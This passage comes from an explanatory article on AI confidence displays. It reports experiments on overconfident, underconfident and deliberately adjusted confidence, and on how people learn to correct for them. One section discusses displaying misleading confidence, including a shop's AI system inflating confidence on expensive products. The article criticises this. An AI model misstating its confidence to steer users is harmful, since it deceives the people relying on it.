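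Lowering the threshold can't solve this, because the missed mistakes are scattered among well over a thousand correct phrases with similar scores. With L = 10 and c = 2, checking the lowest band isn't worthwhile, because each check would save only 0.58 on average. Checking becomes worthwhile when L is above about 34, so someone looking up a drug dose should check it even if the display shows no uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's internal activations may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its repeated answers. Otherwise, finding these mistakes requires an outside source.

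### Experiments with overconfident and underconfident displays

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond when a display is wrong by a known amount. In each of two experiments, 126 people judged which of three American cities a photograph showed. They answered alone, saw a simulated AI system's answer, and then gave a final answer. A percentage and a pointer on a coloured bar showed the system's confidence. The system was right on 70% of the photographs for every group, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

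Participants practised on ten photographs, answered questions about their trust, and then judged 30 more photographs without feedback. In the second experiment, the researchers also told people before the practice whether the system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on the practice answers.

The last three columns below convert the published rates into photographs per person, assuming that people who changed their answer always switched to the system's.

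| Average confidence shown | Recognised the miscalibration | Trust in predictions, from 1 to 7 | Own mistakes corrected | Right answers given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, not told | 29% | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 70%, not told | – | 5.2 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 80%, not told | 26% | 5.2 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 60%, told | 76% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 70%, told | – | 5.0 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
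| 80%, told | 74% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

When people weren't told that the system's displayed confidence was wrong, they gained significantly less from the system than when it was accurate, whether the confidence was too high or too low. The overconfident display led them to give up more right answers without helping them correct more of their own mistakes. With the underconfident display, they ignored advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Few people noticed the problem. When choosing among three possible descriptions of the confidence, they did slightly worse than the one-third expected from guessing, because most assumed it was accurate. Their trust ratings didn't differ significantly, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the harm.

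Telling people that the displayed confidence was wrong made most of them aware of the problem, but it didn't significantly improve their results. Those with the overconfident display gave up about half as many right answers as before, but they also corrected fewer mistakes. Those with the underconfident display trusted the system's predictions less, even though they had been told, in effect, that it was more accurate than its displayed confidence suggested. Li and colleagues suggest that people judged the system as they would a coworker, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

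The wording may also have led people to overcorrect. The message's example of overconfidence was a system that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, but the actual gap was only ten points. A message such as "When this system shows 80%, it is right about 70% of the time" might have been more useful, or the researchers could have displayed the corrected number. The second experiment also combined the message with feedback and used separately recruited participants, so the effect of the message alone is uncertain.

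### Deliberately adjusted confidence

If people use accurate confidence badly, displaying inaccurate confidence might lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and income. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw advice on the same slider, and could then move their marker. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

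In the first round of data, people changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict these changes and used it to find the confidence adjustment that would make final answers most accurate. The adjustment works on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the answer that the advice favours:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β.

For example, if α and β are both 1, a confidence of 60% becomes 80% and one of 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer stays the same, but weak recommendations look much stronger.

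With new American participants, the adjusted advice improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a further test with 50 British participants per task, the adjusted advice raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities, compared with unadjusted advice. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, who found that overconfidence made decisions worse. The results probably differ because the advice was much better than people's own judgment for paintings, but only slightly better in the three-city task. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%. If their mistakes were independent, the advice would be right in about 84% of disagreements, so almost anything that made people accept it more often would help. In the three-city task, the system was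 right 70% of the time and people 65%. Under the same assumption, the system would be right in about 50% of disagreements and the person in about 40%, so more switching would gain little even if people switched at random.

Misstated confidence can also affect judgements that people make later without AI. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with a model that was right 94% of the time, then worked without it. During practice, one group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

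Only the group with the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their average calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect. Novices were right about 70% of the time but often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. The recalibrated model also gave such extreme probabilities on more than 80% of the images, so it gave them no example of caution. People who saw the cautious probabilities seem to have copied the model's general level of certainty without learning which cells were hard to judge, and their accuracy improved no more than that of the other groups.

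### Whether the gains justify a misleading number

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their adjusted display can mislead people, and say the method isn't ready for practical use. One problem is that the same adjustment affects people differently. If a display shows 85% for outputs that are right 75% of the time, someone who tends to ignore good advice may make better decisions. But someone who believes the number and follows the checking rule with L = 10 and c = 2 will skip a check that would prevent an expected loss of 2.5.

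The benefit of adjusting the displayed confidence may also disappear when people find out about the adjustment. They could trust the system less, as participants did when Li and colleagues told them about the miscalibration, or they could learn to discount the numbers, which would cancel the adjustment's effect. Li and colleagues also warn that someone with an interest in the decision could manipulate the displayed confidence at the user's expense. A shop's AI system, for instance, could display higher confidence for expensive products.

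The accuracy gains are too small and too dependent on the task to justify hiding this from users. A designer who wants people to accept more good advice can encourage them openly by showing the accurate percentage next to a message such as "On questions like this, people usually do better when they accept the answer." None of these experiments tested whether that would work as well. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* similarly argues that, in teaching, the accurate probability should stay available and any altered version should be labelled as altered.

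### Calibration that takes account of the user

A display can also be adapted to its users without misstating anything. Suppose an AI system shows a 70% chance of on-time departure for a large group of flights, and 70% of them do leave on time. Among these flights, 80% are on time when the traveller feels unsure, but only 60% when the traveller feels confident. With the flight-booking payoffs described earlier, booking is worthwhile when the chance of leaving on time is above about 64%. The traveller should therefore book when unsure and decline when confident, a rule that people are unlikely to think of themselves.

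*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) defines a property called alignment that rules this out. Alignment means that the outcome never becomes less likely when the person's confidence in it, the system's confidence, or both go up. If a system is perfectly aligned, there is always a best strategy in which higher confidence from the person or the system never makes the person less inclined to choose that outcome. Human-aligned calibration requires both alignment and ordinary calibration. In the example, the system would show 80% when the traveller is unsure and 60% when the traveller is confident, and both numbers would be accurate. To do this, the system has to collect the traveller's confidence first, and its developers need records of how such cases turned out.

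Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 participants. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and could change their guess after seeing an AI system's confidence. When a player's first guess was not the best one, the chance of ending with the best guess was at least 15 percentage points higher in the groups with better alignment.

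However, the researchers created those differences by changing which cards players saw, not by changing the AI system's confidence. Only one comparison shows what a designer could achieve by adjusting the confidence itself. An adjustment based on data from 302 earlier players reduced the worst violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12, and players ended with the best guess about two percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been the best one and weak when it had not. A better adjustment might achieve more, but the benefit measured so far is small.

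### Learning from outcomes

People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated display if they find out quickly whether each output was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw an AI system's answer to a question about moving dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The dots gave no clue, so people had to rely on the confidence. They learned the outcome after each of 50 trials. The system was right half the time, and its confidence was either reasonable, too high, too low, or reversed, so that low confidence meant it was probably right.

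| Confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants did as well when the displayed confidence was too high or too low as when it was reasonable. Those using the overconfident system accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% in the last ten trials. The reversed scale was much harder, with 44% of participants still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% on each of the other scales. Some viewing software reverses AlphaFold's colours in a similar way, and biologists who use it rarely learn within seconds whether a predicted shape was right.

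Conditions in this experiment were unusually good for learning. The displayed confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. Li and Steyvers also note that learning would be harder if feedback came late or not at all.

In ordinary use, people who check only low-confidence outputs tend to notice underconfidence but can miss overconfidence. Someone who checks only outputs marked below 80% will soon notice if those marked 70% are nearly always right. But they may never discover that many outputs marked 90% are wrong unless the mistakes cause visible trouble. Checking a random sample of high-confidence outputs would help. If outputs marked 90% are right only 70% of the time, someone who checks 20 of them will find six mistakes on average instead of the expected two.

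A correction learned on one task may also fail on another. Liu and Cohan used the confidence behind GPT-5's hedges on one set of questions to predict its confidence in individual sentences. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on other kinds. Someone who has learned what "probably" means in a chatbot's trivia answers may have to relearn it for medical ones.
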